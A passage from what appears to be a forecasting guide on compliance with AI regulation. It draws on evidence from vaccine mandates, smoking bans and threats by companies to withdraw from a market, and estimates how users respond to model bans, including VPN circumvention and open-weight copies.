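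The principal's payoff did not fall steadily as the minimum rose. In an invented example, seven agents in ten would freely give 30 units and the other three would give nothing, for an average of 21. A minimum of 10 annoys the generous agents, who cut back to 20, and forces the others up to 10, so the average falls to 17. A minimum of 25 brings everyone to 25, which is above the original average despite the resentment. On this logic, a low minimum is the riskiest kind, because it offends the people who were already doing more and requires little of the rest.

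In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. They largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, but found them usually too small to cancel the benefit of control.

The transparency laws in California and New York look like a low minimum for developers that already test heavily, so a forecaster should watch whether those developers cut their voluntary safety work after a law takes effect. A cut would not prove resentment, because a company may also trim its promises to limit its legal risk.

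Fines can weaken motivation in another way. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. More parents came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have stopped feeling guilty because they were now paying for the extra time, or they may have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen.

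A developer's lawyers could treat California's maximum penalty of $1 million as a fee for an early release worth $100 million, much as parents may treat a daycare's fine for late pickup as a fee for extra care. But a statutory fine also brings a public finding that the company broke the law, which the parents never faced. Developers are most likely to treat the fine as a fee where the state settles quietly and the company admits nothing.

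### Certain rules and doubtful ones

People are more likely to accept a rule if they believe it is certain to take effect. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) studied 76 students. They told some that lower city speed limits would definitely take effect, and others that the limits would probably take effect but still needed officials' votes. Compared with students who read about no new law, those told the limits were certain liked them more, and those told they were only likely liked them less. Both effects came from frequent drivers, who had something to lose.

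A second study asked 258 Americans about a ban on using phones while driving. Those who thought the ban was certain played down the importance of phoning from the car, a response psychologists call rationalisation. Those who thought it was only very likely valued the freedom more, so even a small chance that the ban would not happen was enough to produce reactance.

These were small studies of attitudes, and nobody's driving changed. *Turning Restriction Into Change* reports a small experiment on a compulsory environmental scheme, which found no significant rise in reactance under either an absolute or a less absolute mandate. There is much more evidence on timing. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, combined surveys of 49,674 people with six experiments and found more reactance to planned policies than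 to policies already in force. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans, seatbelt laws and speed limits, according to TUM's *Why people reject new rules* (2025). In the experiments, some participants read that a rule was coming and others that it had been in place for a year. People think mostly about what they will lose before a rule starts, and pay more attention to what society gains once it is in force.

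So developers would probably be less angry a year after one of the three federal AI bills became law than complaints about the bills in December 2026 suggest, unless the law still looked reversible because of a pending court case or an election. The FRONTIER Act's temporary bans could also keep developers angry. Laurin and colleagues count time-limited restrictions as less than absolute, but they tested only the effect of doubt about whether a rule would pass.

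Companies would object most loudly before a law passed even if nobody in them felt reactance, because lobbying is most effective while legislators can still change the text. So forecasters can't treat the timing of corporate opposition as evidence of reactance.

### From people to companies

A mandate may anger a company's founders and engineers, though not the company itself, and it may also anger volunteers who work on open-source models. How much their anger matters depends on whether they can act on it alone.

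At a large developer, lawyers, senior managers and a board would normally review a decision to defy a regulator, and they have time to calm down and reasons to consider the consequences. A founder with voting control can overrule them, so a forecast for that company should give more weight to the founder's temper and past conduct. Engineers rarely decide whether the company obeys, but they run the tests and write the reports. Those who resent the rule could do the bare minimum, which would look like token compliance from outside, while those who support it may report their employer's shortcuts.

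Open-source developers face fewer checks. Suppose a government orders the withdrawal of a model that 200 people have saved, and each has a 2 per cent chance of posting it again in protest. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98^200 = 98 per cent.

Almost everyone in this example obeys, but the model remains available. At a frontier developer that keeps its weights secret, a similar amount of individual anger might have no visible effect.

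A rule can also anger people it doesn't bind. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Americans who opposed mandates reacted even to one that covered only health workers, though less strongly than to one that covered them. A law for five frontier developers could similarly anger thousands of programmers whose work will never come near its threshold. They have nothing to disobey, so their anger belongs in the forecast of political opposition rather than in the compliance rate.

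Research on managers in other industries suggests that emotion affects how businesses respond. In *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) studied the heads of Australian nursing homes. The threat of sanctions seemed to improve compliance among even-tempered managers but to backfire among more emotional ones. In *Going by the Book*, Bardach and Kagan (1982) argued that inspectors make cooperative American businesses resist when they enforce rules to the letter in cases where the rules make little sense. Both works suggest that inspectors' conduct matters as well as the text of the law. These findings may not carry over to frontier developers, because they have compliance departments, whereas a nursing home often has one manager who deals with inspectors in person.

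None of this research studied people who build AI. The participants were members of the public, students and players of laboratory games, so the results can't be used to estimate how often founders, engineers or open-source developers would defy a mandate. Public statements are a poor substitute, because a founder who wants a weaker law has a reason to exaggerate their anger. It would be better to survey staff anonymously about one specific duty, before and after it takes effect, and compare their answers with what their companies filed.

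Until such evidence exists, the adjustment for a large developer's anger should be small. When several of the signs below are present, it seems reasonable to lower the 65 to 85 per cent range for keeping a specific commitment by up to five percentage points. That figure is a judgement, and it should be larger for a company whose founder decides alone. For open-source developers, the forecaster should estimate how many people could defeat the rule by themselves instead of using an average.

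### Signs that predict defiance

The first three signs have the best experimental support. The others rest on thinner evidence or on reasoning from it.

- **Prior opposition:** many of the people bound by the rule objected to this specific duty before officials announced it.
- **A valued freedom:** the rule stops something they do now, such as publishing weights, and leaves no close substitute.
- **Doubt about the rule's future:** they expect a court, a new government or an expiry date to end it.
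- **Orders without reasons:** officials threaten and command but don't explain what the rule would prevent. In the German experiment, explaining the benefits of vaccination reduced anger about the mandate.
- **A low minimum:** the rule demands less than careful developers already do, and officials present it as a response to their bad faith.
- **A fine that looks like a fee:** the penalty is small, and paying it ends the matter.
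- **Power to act alone:** one founder or volunteer can defy the rule without anyone else's agreement.

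## Checking stated resistance against behaviour under real mandates

People who seem defiant may still comply with a mandate when the deadline arrives. COVID-19 vaccine mandates are a good way to measure how often this happens, because pollsters asked people whether they would comply, and governments and employers then counted how many did.

### Vaccine certificates

In 2021 several governments began admitting people to restaurants, concerts and other venues only if they could show vaccination, a recent negative test or recovery from the disease. Some surveys had suggested that this would put people off the vaccine. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer tested the idea in six countries using synthetic control, which combined data from similar countries without such rules to estimate how many doses each of the six would have given without them.

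Vaccinations rose about 20 days before COVID-19 certificates took effect and stayed higher for up to 40 days afterwards, according to the University of Oxford's *COVID-19 certificates may boost vaccine uptake in countries with below average coverage* (2021). The gain was 243,151 doses per million people in Israel, 127,823 in France, 66,382 in Italy and 64,952 in Switzerland. Mills and Rüttenauer found no significant gain in Germany, where more people were already vaccinated, or in Denmark, where supplies were short.

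People under 30 responded most. Where the rule covered only nightclubs and large events, the biggest increase in vaccination was among those under 20. Some may well have been angry about the restriction, but many got vaccinated to keep going out.

Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Vaccine Uptake*, compared the change in weekly first doses in Canadian provinces that had announced certificates with the change in those that had not yet done so. An announcement raised weekly first doses by 66 per cent on average. By the end of October 2021, the certificates had added between 790,000 and 989,000 first doses, or 2.4 to 3 per cent of the eligible population.

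Both figures describe the same success, but the second is more useful to a forecaster. About 83 per cent of eligible Canadians already had a first dose when the provinces made their announcements. The certificates therefore led roughly one in six of the remaining 17 per cent to get vaccinated within about three months, while most of that group remained unvaccinated.

*The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* gives separate estimates for three European countries, up to the end of 2021.

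| Country | Extra doses per 100 people (University of Oxford) | Percentage points added to first-dose uptake by October (Karaivanov and colleagues) | Percentage points added by December (*The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 12.8 | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| Italy | 6.6 | 12.1 | 9.7 |
| Germany | No significant effect | 4.7 | 6.2 |

The columns measure different things over different periods, so they should not match exactly. Their real disagreement is over Germany. In the December estimates, the German effect became significant only in late November, when the government extended certificates to workplaces, which people can avoid less easily than nightclubs.

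The results are also less favourable for outright compulsion. Austria announced a general vaccination mandate, and *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* found that daily doses there kept falling. According to *Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue*, Austria withdrew the mandate as society became more polarised over it. Nobody can know how many Austrians would have refused under sustained enforcement, so a forecaster should record the case as a political failure and leave it out when calculating the refusal rate.

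### Threats to quit and actual departures

In October 2021, KFF (2021), a health policy research organisation, asked unvaccinated American workers what they would do if their employer required the COVID-19 vaccine. Thirty-seven per cent said they would leave their job if weekly testing was an alternative, and 72 per cent said they would if it was not. Only 5 per cent of unvaccinated adults said they had left a job over a mandate.

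Only a quarter of workers had faced a mandate by then, so it would be wrong to conclude that 5 out of every 72 people carried out their threat. Records from individual employers avoid this problem. Scientific American's *Unvaccinated Workers Say They'd Rather Quit Than Get a Shot* describes Houston Methodist Hospital, which had 25,000 workers, about 15 per cent of them unvaccinated. After its mandate, 153 people, about 4 per cent of the unvaccinated, resigned or lost their jobs. Another 617 received an exemption or a deferral, four times as many as left.

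Exemptions also help explain why New York's vaccine mandate took far fewer police officers off the streets than their unions had warned. Five NYPD police unions (2021) said the city was about to remove 10,000 officers, which was the number who were unvaccinated. Axios' *89 NYPD officers on leave due to vaccine mandate* (2021) reported that 89 were on unpaid leave the day after the mandate took effect. Newsday's *More NYPD officers on unpaid leave due to COVID-19 vaccine mandate* reported that thousands of police and firefighters had claimed exemptions and were still working while the city reviewed their claims, so the city had postponed part of the confrontation.

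A forecaster should count more than resignations, because a count of resignations alone would have missed most of the refusal under Washington State's vaccine mandate. About 3 per cent of the 63,000 workers covered had left by the deadline (O'Sullivan, 2021, *Nearly 1,900 Washington state workers quit or are fired*). Kent Reporter's *Rather than get vaccine, nearly 1,900 state workers lose jobs* reports that the state fired 1,696 of the 1,887 who left, while 112 resigned and 79 retired.

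The state's compliance figures need similar care. The Washington State Office of Financial Management's *Washington State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandate Data* (2021) reports that 49 per cent of staff were verified as vaccinated in early September and 92 per cent at the October deadline. Some of that rise came from workers who were already vaccinated and were only handing in proof. The rate also rose because people who had left were no longer counted in the total.

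The threat of departures proved more serious in England. The government required staff in care homes for the elderly to have two doses of a Covid-19 vaccine by November 2021. Its central estimate was that homes would need to replace about 7 per cent of their workers, and it assumed they would replace nearly all of them. In *Covid-19 vaccines as a condition of employment*, Girma and Paton compared these homes with other English social care and with Welsh care homes, where the mandate did not apply, and found that staffing fell by 3 to 4 per cent.

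The outcome was worse than officials expected, because that figure, half of what the government predicted, is the loss that remained after homes had hired replacements. The effect was strongest where unemployment was low and staff could easily find other work. The mandate also left 28,000 to 41,000 fewer unvaccinated workers in the homes. Girma and Paton found no evidence that it reduced deaths among residents, but their estimate for deaths was uncertain.

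McGarry, Gandhi and colleagues (2022) found no significant rise in reported staff shortages at US nursing homes after state vaccine mandates (*Association of State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates With Staff Vaccination Coverage*). However, the homes reported their own shortages, and admitting to one could bring trouble with regulators.

Letting workers take regular tests instead of getting vaccinated made the mandates easier to accept but less effective. Staff vaccination rose by 6.9 percentage points in states with a strict mandate, though the confidence interval just reached zero, and by 3.1 points in states with a testing option. Wang, Stoecker and colleagues (2024), in *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers*, found that vaccination rose by about 3.5 points two weeks after a mandate was announced, but found no significant gain where workers could choose testing.

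### Did mandates damage later cooperation?

People may obey one rule and then become less cooperative in other ways. Sprengholz and colleagues found signs of this in what angry people said they would do. Stephen Rains and Adam Richards looked for the same effect in US vaccination records in a 2024 study, which CIDRAP summarises in *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*.

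Researchers found no significant change in COVID-19 vaccination in 19 states during the two months after mandates began. They also found lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines in states with mandates than in 22 states that had banned them.

The first result is weaker than it sounds because the mandates covered only certain groups, such as state employees. If a mandate covers 5 per cent of a state's population and raises vaccination among them by seven percentage points, the state's overall rate rises by only 0.35 points. Rains and Richards acknowledged that they had too little data to detect small effects.

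The second result depends on Rains and Richards' decision to adjust for each state's COVID-19 vaccination rate when comparing states, because a mandate may itself change that rate. Suppose two states both reach 70 per cent, one without a mandate and the other with a mandate that raised its rate from 65 per cent. People in the mandate state were less keen on vaccines to begin with, so they would probably get fewer flu shots even if the mandate had no effect on flu vaccination.

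Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, removed the adjustment for the COVID-19 vaccination rate and found that mandate states had significantly higher uptake of both boosters and flu vaccines. Rains and Richards replied with models that also controlled for people's earlier attitudes and flu vaccination, and the negative results remained. Fitzgerald, in *Response to “Reply to Fitzgerald”* (2024), kept those controls but dropped the COVID-19 vaccination rate, and the results reversed again.

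Fitzgerald's objection is convincing, but it does not show that mandates improved later cooperation, because states that adopted mandates differed in many other ways from states that banned them. In other research, Fayaz Farkhad, Jung and colleagues (2023) found that policies supporting vaccination strengthened people's intentions to get boosters and vaccinate their children, but McMaster Health Forum (2024) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that mandates may reduce trust and willingness to be vaccinated.

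The best recent evidence for reactance outside the laboratory comes from bans on mandates. *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (Brosi, Tung and colleagues, 2026) compared counties on either side of state borders. After governors banned proof-of-vaccination rules by executive order, weekly first doses rose by about 38 to 44 per cent more than in neighbouring counties over the next eight weeks. Brosi and colleagues think people felt free to choose the vaccine once nobody could force them to have it. But they found no significant effect when legislatures passed the bans, or when all the bans were analysed together, so this explanation needs more support.

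For an AI rule, the evidence is too mixed to justify raising or lowering the central estimate of later cooperation, but it does justify a wider range. If a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a developer will keep sharing safety information voluntarily, a new mandate might widen the range from 75–85 per cent to 65–90 per cent.

### Smoking in Irish pubs

Most of the vaccine mandates ended too soon to show whether people come to accept a rule. Ireland's ban on smoking in workplaces, including pubs, began in March 2004 and has a much longer record. Fong, Hyland, Borland and colleagues surveyed smokers a few months before the ban and again about nine months after it began (*Reductions in Tobacco Smoke Pollution and Increases in Support for Smoke-Free Public Places*, 2006).

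The share of the Irish smokers who reported smoking in pubs fell from nearly all before the ban to about one in twenty afterwards. Official inspections in the first year found that more than nine in ten premises complied. Support for a complete ban in pubs rose from about one in eight smokers to nearly half. Most smokers were therefore obeying a rule that more than half of them still did not fully support, and a forecast of disobedience based on their disapproval would have been badly wrong.

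The smoking ban and the vaccine certificates both took little effort to comply with and were practical to enforce. A smoker only had to step outside, and a vaccine was free and took a few minutes. Other customers could see a lit cigarette, and staff at the door could check a certificate. The state could penalise a pub owner instead of pursuing every smoker, and vaccine mandates similarly relied on employers.

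A mandate can succeed despite political division. McGarry and colleagues found that strict mandates raised staff vaccination by 14.3 points in Republican-leaning counties, more than in Democratic-leaning ones. Fewer workers in the Republican-leaning counties had already been vaccinated, which left more room for improvement. Austria's experience suggests that polarisation may be a greater danger to a rule's survival than to compliance while the rule is in force.

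### Converting a stated refusal rate

To turn a survey into a forecast, multiply the share of people who say they will refuse, s, by the share of those people who will follow through, f:

expected refusal = s × f

The vaccine evidence gives a wide range for f. If Houston Methodist's 3,750 unvaccinated workers had threatened to leave at the national survey's rate of 72 per cent, 2,700 would have made the threat. The hospital lost 153 workers, or about 6 per cent of that number. Some hospital workers were already used to vaccine requirements, so 6 per cent may be too low for other workplaces.

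KFF's national figures suggest a higher rate. Nine per cent of all adults were unvaccinated workers who said they would leave, and 1 per cent of adults had left. If a quarter of those who threatened to leave had faced a mandate, they made up about 2.25 per cent of adults, and f was 1 / 2.25, or 44 per cent. The estimate is rough because 1 per cent of KFF's sample was only about 15 people. It is probably also too high, because people who had threatened to leave but then got vaccinated were no longer counted among the unvaccinated.

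A reasonable range for f is therefore 5 to 45 per cent. The central estimate of 15 per cent is a judgement between two imperfect sources.

Suppose a licensing law required every engineer with access to a model's weights to pass a government background check. A frontier developer has 2,000 such engineers, and 30 per cent say they would resign rather than undergo the check.

| Follow-through | Expected resignations | Share of engineers |
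|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 1.5% |
| 15% | 90 | 4.5% |
| 45% | 270 | 13.5% |

For AI engineers, f may be higher than 15 per cent because they can find other jobs easily, like the English care workers in areas with low unemployment. But if the law covers every frontier developer, an engineer who wants to keep doing the same work cannot avoid a check by changing employers. If f were 25 per cent, the developer would lose 150 engineers, or 7.5 per cent.

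The calculation leaves out people who never threatened to refuse but will fail to comply. This group is probably small when an employer checks everyone, but it would be large under a law like New York's hiring rule, where many employers posted nothing and few said why.

### When companies threaten to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company later signed the safety chapter of the European code, and in November 2026 it was still dealing with the Commission's questions.

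California provides a less useful test. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill, and warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, so the warning was never tested. After SB 53 became law, OpenAI published the framework the law required and went on releasing models. But SB 53 lacks some of the duties that made SB 1047 contentious, including outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, so OpenAI's acceptance of it does not show that the earlier warning was unfounded.

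Because AI laws have produced so few clear threats, it helps to add cases from laws that made technology companies pay for news.

| Company and rule | Threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, EU AI Act, 2023 | Stop operating in the EU | Stayed |
| Google, Australian news law, 2021 | Withdraw its search engine | Stayed, after making deals with publishers |
| Facebook, Australian news law, 2021 | Block news | Blocked it for about a week, until the government agreed to amendments |
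| Meta, Canadian news law, 2023 | Block news | Blocked it |
| Google, Canadian news law, 2023 | Remove news links | Kept them, after agreeing a fixed annual payment |
| Meta, EU rules, 2024 | Withhold multimodal models | Denied European companies a direct licence |

Neither of the two companies that threatened to withdraw their main service did so. Companies carried out three of the four threats to drop a smaller service or product, at least for a while. These cases are well known and too few to give a base rate, but the pattern fits the companies' incentives. Facebook could drop news and keep most of its advertising, whereas leaving Europe would cost a frontier developer a large part of its income.

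Companies can also get the rule changed, which a hospital worker usually can't. Suppose a developer threatens to leave over a bill, and there is a 50 per cent chance that legislators soften it in response. If they don't, there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer leaves. The chance of an exit is then 0.5 × 0.10, or 5 per cent. A forecaster who looked only at exits would call the threat a bluff, even though it had a 50 per cent chance of softening the bill.

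For a large market such as the EU, a company's public threat to withdraw should raise the estimated chance of a complete exit only slightly, from under 3 per cent a year to perhaps 5 per cent. If the threat concerns one product and the rule takes effect unchanged, a 30 to 60 per cent chance that the company withholds the product for at least a month seems reasonable.

### One injection and a continuing duty

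The vaccine evidence applies best to duties that a company can finish in one step, such as registering with New York State. A company is either on the register or not, and registering costs little. For such duties, strong complaints beforehand should barely lower the forecast of compliance.

Most AI safety duties continue for as long as the company builds models. A worker who gave in and got vaccinated could not undo it, but a developer that prepares its first report carefully can become careless with later ones. If a large developer has an independent 95 per cent chance of properly sending each quarterly risk summary that California requires, it has a 54 per cent chance (0.95^12) of sending all twelve properly over three years.

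The burden of compliance can also grow. A second vaccine dose took about as long as the first, but testing a more capable model may take months longer than testing its predecessor. Rivals may also gain more from each month of delay.

Compliance is also harder to check. An employer could confirm a worker's compliance from a vaccination record, but a safety report does not by itself show whether the tests behind it were adequate. For such duties, AI companies' record on their specific commitments is a better starting point for predicting compliance than the high compliance rates under vaccine mandates.

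## Estimating how users respond to a ban on an AI model

A provider can obey a deployment ban completely while many of its users keep using the model. A forecast therefore needs separate estimates for the provider and its users.

People who lose a service can stop using AI for the task, switch to a permitted substitute, or reach the banned service anyway. They usually reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. If q is the share who stop, s the share who switch and c the share who circumvent the ban,

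q + s + c = 1.

Someone who does two of these things belongs in the group for the one they spend more time on. All three shares change quickly at first, so the forecaster should estimate them for the first few days and again for about two months later.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded to them. During the block, programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's models, and guides to bypassing the block soon appeared online.

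Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They measured output here as the chance of releasing a finished piece of software on a given day, and found the drop only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. For those users, the chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4 per cent. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

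A year later the same economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. It found no significant change in Italian developers' overall output, so forecasters should no longer use the earlier estimate of a 50 per cent drop. Less experienced developers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two working days, while experienced ones resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

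Neither version shows how many Italians kept using ChatGPT, because developers could have maintained their output by reaching ChatGPT through a VPN, using Copilot or working without AI. Google search data are more informative. Searches about VPNs rose 52 points above the expected level on the first working day, then returned towards normal over the next three days. Over the week, about 9 per cent more people used Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to an anonymity network.

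Google scales searches within each country, so the 52-point figure shows how sharply interest in VPNs rose, not how many people were interested. The quick fall is also ambiguous, because people stop searching whether they have found a VPN or given up. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, found that VPN searches rose during it and returned to their earlier level once it ended. The Italian data therefore suggest that users do most of their adjusting within a week, but they don't give a value for c.

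### Grok, Fable and other withdrawals

Indonesia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same that weekend. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) reports that Grok had been producing sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent. The governments relied on internet providers to block Grok in the domain name system, the internet's address book. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reports that users easily got past the block with free or cheap VPNs. The ease of getting past the block shows how many people could have kept using Grok, which may be far more than the number who did.

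A provider can do much more than an internet company to cut users off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on its own staff (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension*). Anthropic then cut off every customer (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A VPN didn't help because the models were off everywhere. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). For those few weeks c was probably close to zero, and customers who still needed a model had to use a different one.

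Some users cannot easily replace what they lose. A Chinese rule that took effect in July 2026 forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their AI-companion apps, and *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes users grieving for their companions. A programmer can switch to another coding assistant in minutes, but someone who has talked to the same companion for a year may see no substitute. The forecaster should therefore estimate s separately for each main use of a model.

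Evidence from Russia suggests that identity checks stop many people who could get past a location block. Anthropic does not officially offer Claude there, but many Russians had found ways to use it. In mid-November 2026 the company tightened its rules, blocking some accounts and asking other users for documents. Charter 97's *Nearly 90% Of Russians Have No Access To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an estimate by the Russian firm MWS AI that up to 90 per cent of Claude's users in Russia may have faced restrictions, and that fewer than 5 per cent of those who submitted documents passed. The headline wrongly extends this to all Russians and all AI. The estimate is also rough, because MWS AI based it on industry contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying subscribers.

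Governments would struggle to achieve the same through the network. Jones (2026) argues in *Lawmakers Can't Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try* that closing every workaround would take more identity checking, surveillance and control of people's devices than most liberal democracies will accept.

### Ranges from better-measured bans

The best measurements of how users respond to a ban come from pornography sites. Since 2023, 25 US states have required these sites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, blocked users in nearly all of those states rather than check their ages, while two big rivals ignored the laws and stayed open.

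*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) tracked browsing on a panel of about 550,000 American devices, using software that recorded visits even when the owner used a VPN. Of the time people had spent on sites that later restricted access, 59 per cent stayed on those sites, 21 per cent moved to sites that ignored the law, and 21 per cent went to neither (figures are rounded). The pattern settled within a week and held for the two months of the study.

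Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on restricted sites, because they could not observe it directly. This seems reasonable, but that time may include a few visits to a page announcing the block. They also missed private browsing. A bigger problem for a forecaster is that 59 per cent is a share of time, not of people. Among devices that visited any adult site, the heaviest third averaged 37 minutes a week and the lightest third about eight seconds, so the figure mostly describes heavy users.

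Search data on the same laws show similar behaviour but are harder to convert into shares of users. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found that after three months, searches for the main complying site had fallen 51 per cent, while searches for a rival that ignored the law had risen 48 per cent and searches for VPNs 24 per cent. These percentages are changes from different baselines, so they cannot be added or subtracted. Google also determines location by internet address, so someone who turns on a VPN before searching is not counted in their state's figures.

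The United Kingdom began enforcing age checks on pornography under its Online Safety Act in July 2025, and the BBC reported that VPN apps topped the download charts within days. The charts show that VPNs had more downloads than other apps that week, but not how many people installed one, whether they were adults avoiding an identity check or children avoiding the ban, or whether they still used it a month later.

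An AI ban should usually produce less circumvention than these laws, because a user can often find another good chatbot that is legal and free. Americans who wanted pornography also had alternatives, but the biggest were sites that were breaking the same law. If some AI providers ignore a ban that covers several models, the forecaster should count users who move to those providers separately from users who switch to a permitted substitute.

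### Sudden blocks and gradual ones

China blocked Instagram overnight on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. The political scientists Will Hobbs and Margaret Roberts estimated the effect from posts that users tagged with a location in mainland China. The number of people posting each day fell to 53 per cent of its earlier level. Anyone still posting needed a VPN, and within a day one VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among Chinese iPhone downloads.

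New VPN users could also reach sites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts in mainland China jumped more than sixfold on the day of the block, and the new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes. They had apparently installed VPNs to keep an old habit rather than to defy the government. An AI ban could have the same side effect, since a person who installs a VPN to reach one banned model can then reach all the others.

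Roberts told Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, that people are impatient, so making information slightly harder to reach can greatly reduce how many read it. An obvious block can draw attention to what the government wants to hide and give people a reason to learn how to get around it. China slowed Google for years before fully blocking it in 2014, which may have given users time to switch to other services.

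That explanation is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned sudden and gradual blocks. Instagram also had no close Chinese substitute, and people ran little risk of punishment for using a VPN. The data cover only users who tagged their location, some of whom may already have had VPNs. The block led many people to use VPNs, but it still cut Instagram's active users by almost half.

A gradual ban also leaves a dangerous model available for longer. Suppose a model has a million users, and 140,000 people would still reach it each week after a sudden ban, but only 80,000 after access is phased out evenly over ten weeks. During the phase-out, an average of 540,000 people would have access, 400,000 more than under the sudden ban, which adds up to four million extra user-weeks. After that, the gradual ban would leave 60,000 fewer people with access each week, so it would take another 67 weeks to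 offset the extra access. For a model that could cause serious harm this year, the sudden ban is better even though it provokes more circumvention.

### Models that users can download

All of these bans covered services that someone could switch off or block. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without an account or an internet connection, and neither the developer nor the government can recall the copy.

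A ban can still slow the spread of new copies. Suppose 20,000 people in a country have the model's weights and another 3,000 would download them each month. A ban removes the model from the main hosting sites and cuts downloads by 80 per cent, to 600 a month, all from foreign sites and file sharing. After a year, 27,200 people have copies, which is about half the 56,000 who would have had them without the ban but 7,200 more than when it began.

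The largest open models need expensive servers, so many people use them through a cloud company, which can switch off its copy. The forecaster should treat these people like users of any other hosted service. The forecaster should also assume that nearly everyone with a private copy of a banned model can keep using it, though most businesses will stop because an inspector or a former employee could report them.

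Use of old copies of a banned model will probably decline as better models appear, even without a ban, so a forecaster shouldn't credit the ban with that decline. Nor should a forecaster assume that the decline removes the danger, because one determined person needs only one working copy to cause harm.

The ranges below are judgements for the period after the first week.

| How the ban works | Former users who still reach the model | Main basis |
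|---|---|---|
| Provider switches the model off worldwide | Under 1% | Suspension of Fable 5 |
| Provider checks identity as well as location | 1–10% | Claude in Russia |
| Block by location, with good legal substitutes | 5–25% | Pornography laws and Instagram, reduced for better substitutes and for occasional users |
| Block by location, with no close substitute | 25–60% | Instagram in China |
| User already holds the weights | 80–100% of holders | Nobody can recall the copies |

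### A million users after a ban

Suppose a government orders a provider to block a popular chatbot by location. The model's weights are secret, several good rivals remain legal, and users face no penalty for getting around the block. The chatbot has a million weekly users in the country. The percentages below are assumptions for the second week onwards.

| Type of user | Number | Stop | Switch | Reach it anyway |
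|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 600,000 | 40% (240,000) | 55% (330,000) | 5% (30,000) |
| Regular | 300,000 | 15% (45,000) | 65% (195,000) | 20% (60,000) |
| Heavy | 100,000 | 5% (5,000) | 45% (45,000) | 50% (50,000) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 290,000 | 570,000 | 140,000 |

If 40 per cent of the eventual circumventers have a working VPN on the first working day and half of the eventual switchers have chosen a replacement, 56,000 people would reach the chatbot, 285,000 would use a rival and 659,000 would use neither. A count of users that day would therefore overstate how effective the ban will be. The example assumes the shares stay constant after the first week, as they did in the pornography study, though that study lasted only two months.

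The 140,000 people who get around the ban are 14 per cent of users but account for a much larger share of use. If heavy users spent ten hours a week with the chatbot before the ban, regular users two hours and occasional users 12 minutes, the total was 1.72 million hours a week. Those who get around the ban still spend 626,000 hours a week, or 36 per cent of that total, if their habits don't change.

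The result depends mostly on how good the substitutes are. If good substitutes meant that only 2 per cent of occasional users, 10 per cent of regular users and 30 per cent of heavy users got around the ban, the total would be 72,000. If weaker substitutes raised those shares to 10, 40 and 70 per cent, it would be 250,000. If the provider later added identity checks that reached 90 per cent of the 140,000, and 5 per cent of those checked passed, about 20,000 would still have access.

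The people it is most important to stop may be the least typical in how they respond to a safety ban. Suppose 1,000 of the million users want the model's help with a cyberattack, and 80 per cent of them would set up a VPN to get around the ban. The ban would cut the chatbot's total use by 64 per cent but the number of would-be attackers using it by only 20 per cent.

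## Assessing whether the rule will be seen as legitimate

Drivers stop at red lights on empty roads, where they face almost no risk of a fine. The American psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people often obey because they think an authority is legitimate, meaning that it has the right to make the rule and that they ought to follow it. His book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews in Chicago, argues that legitimacy depends heavily on fair procedure. For example, someone who loses a court case may still accept the result if the judge listened and explained the decision.

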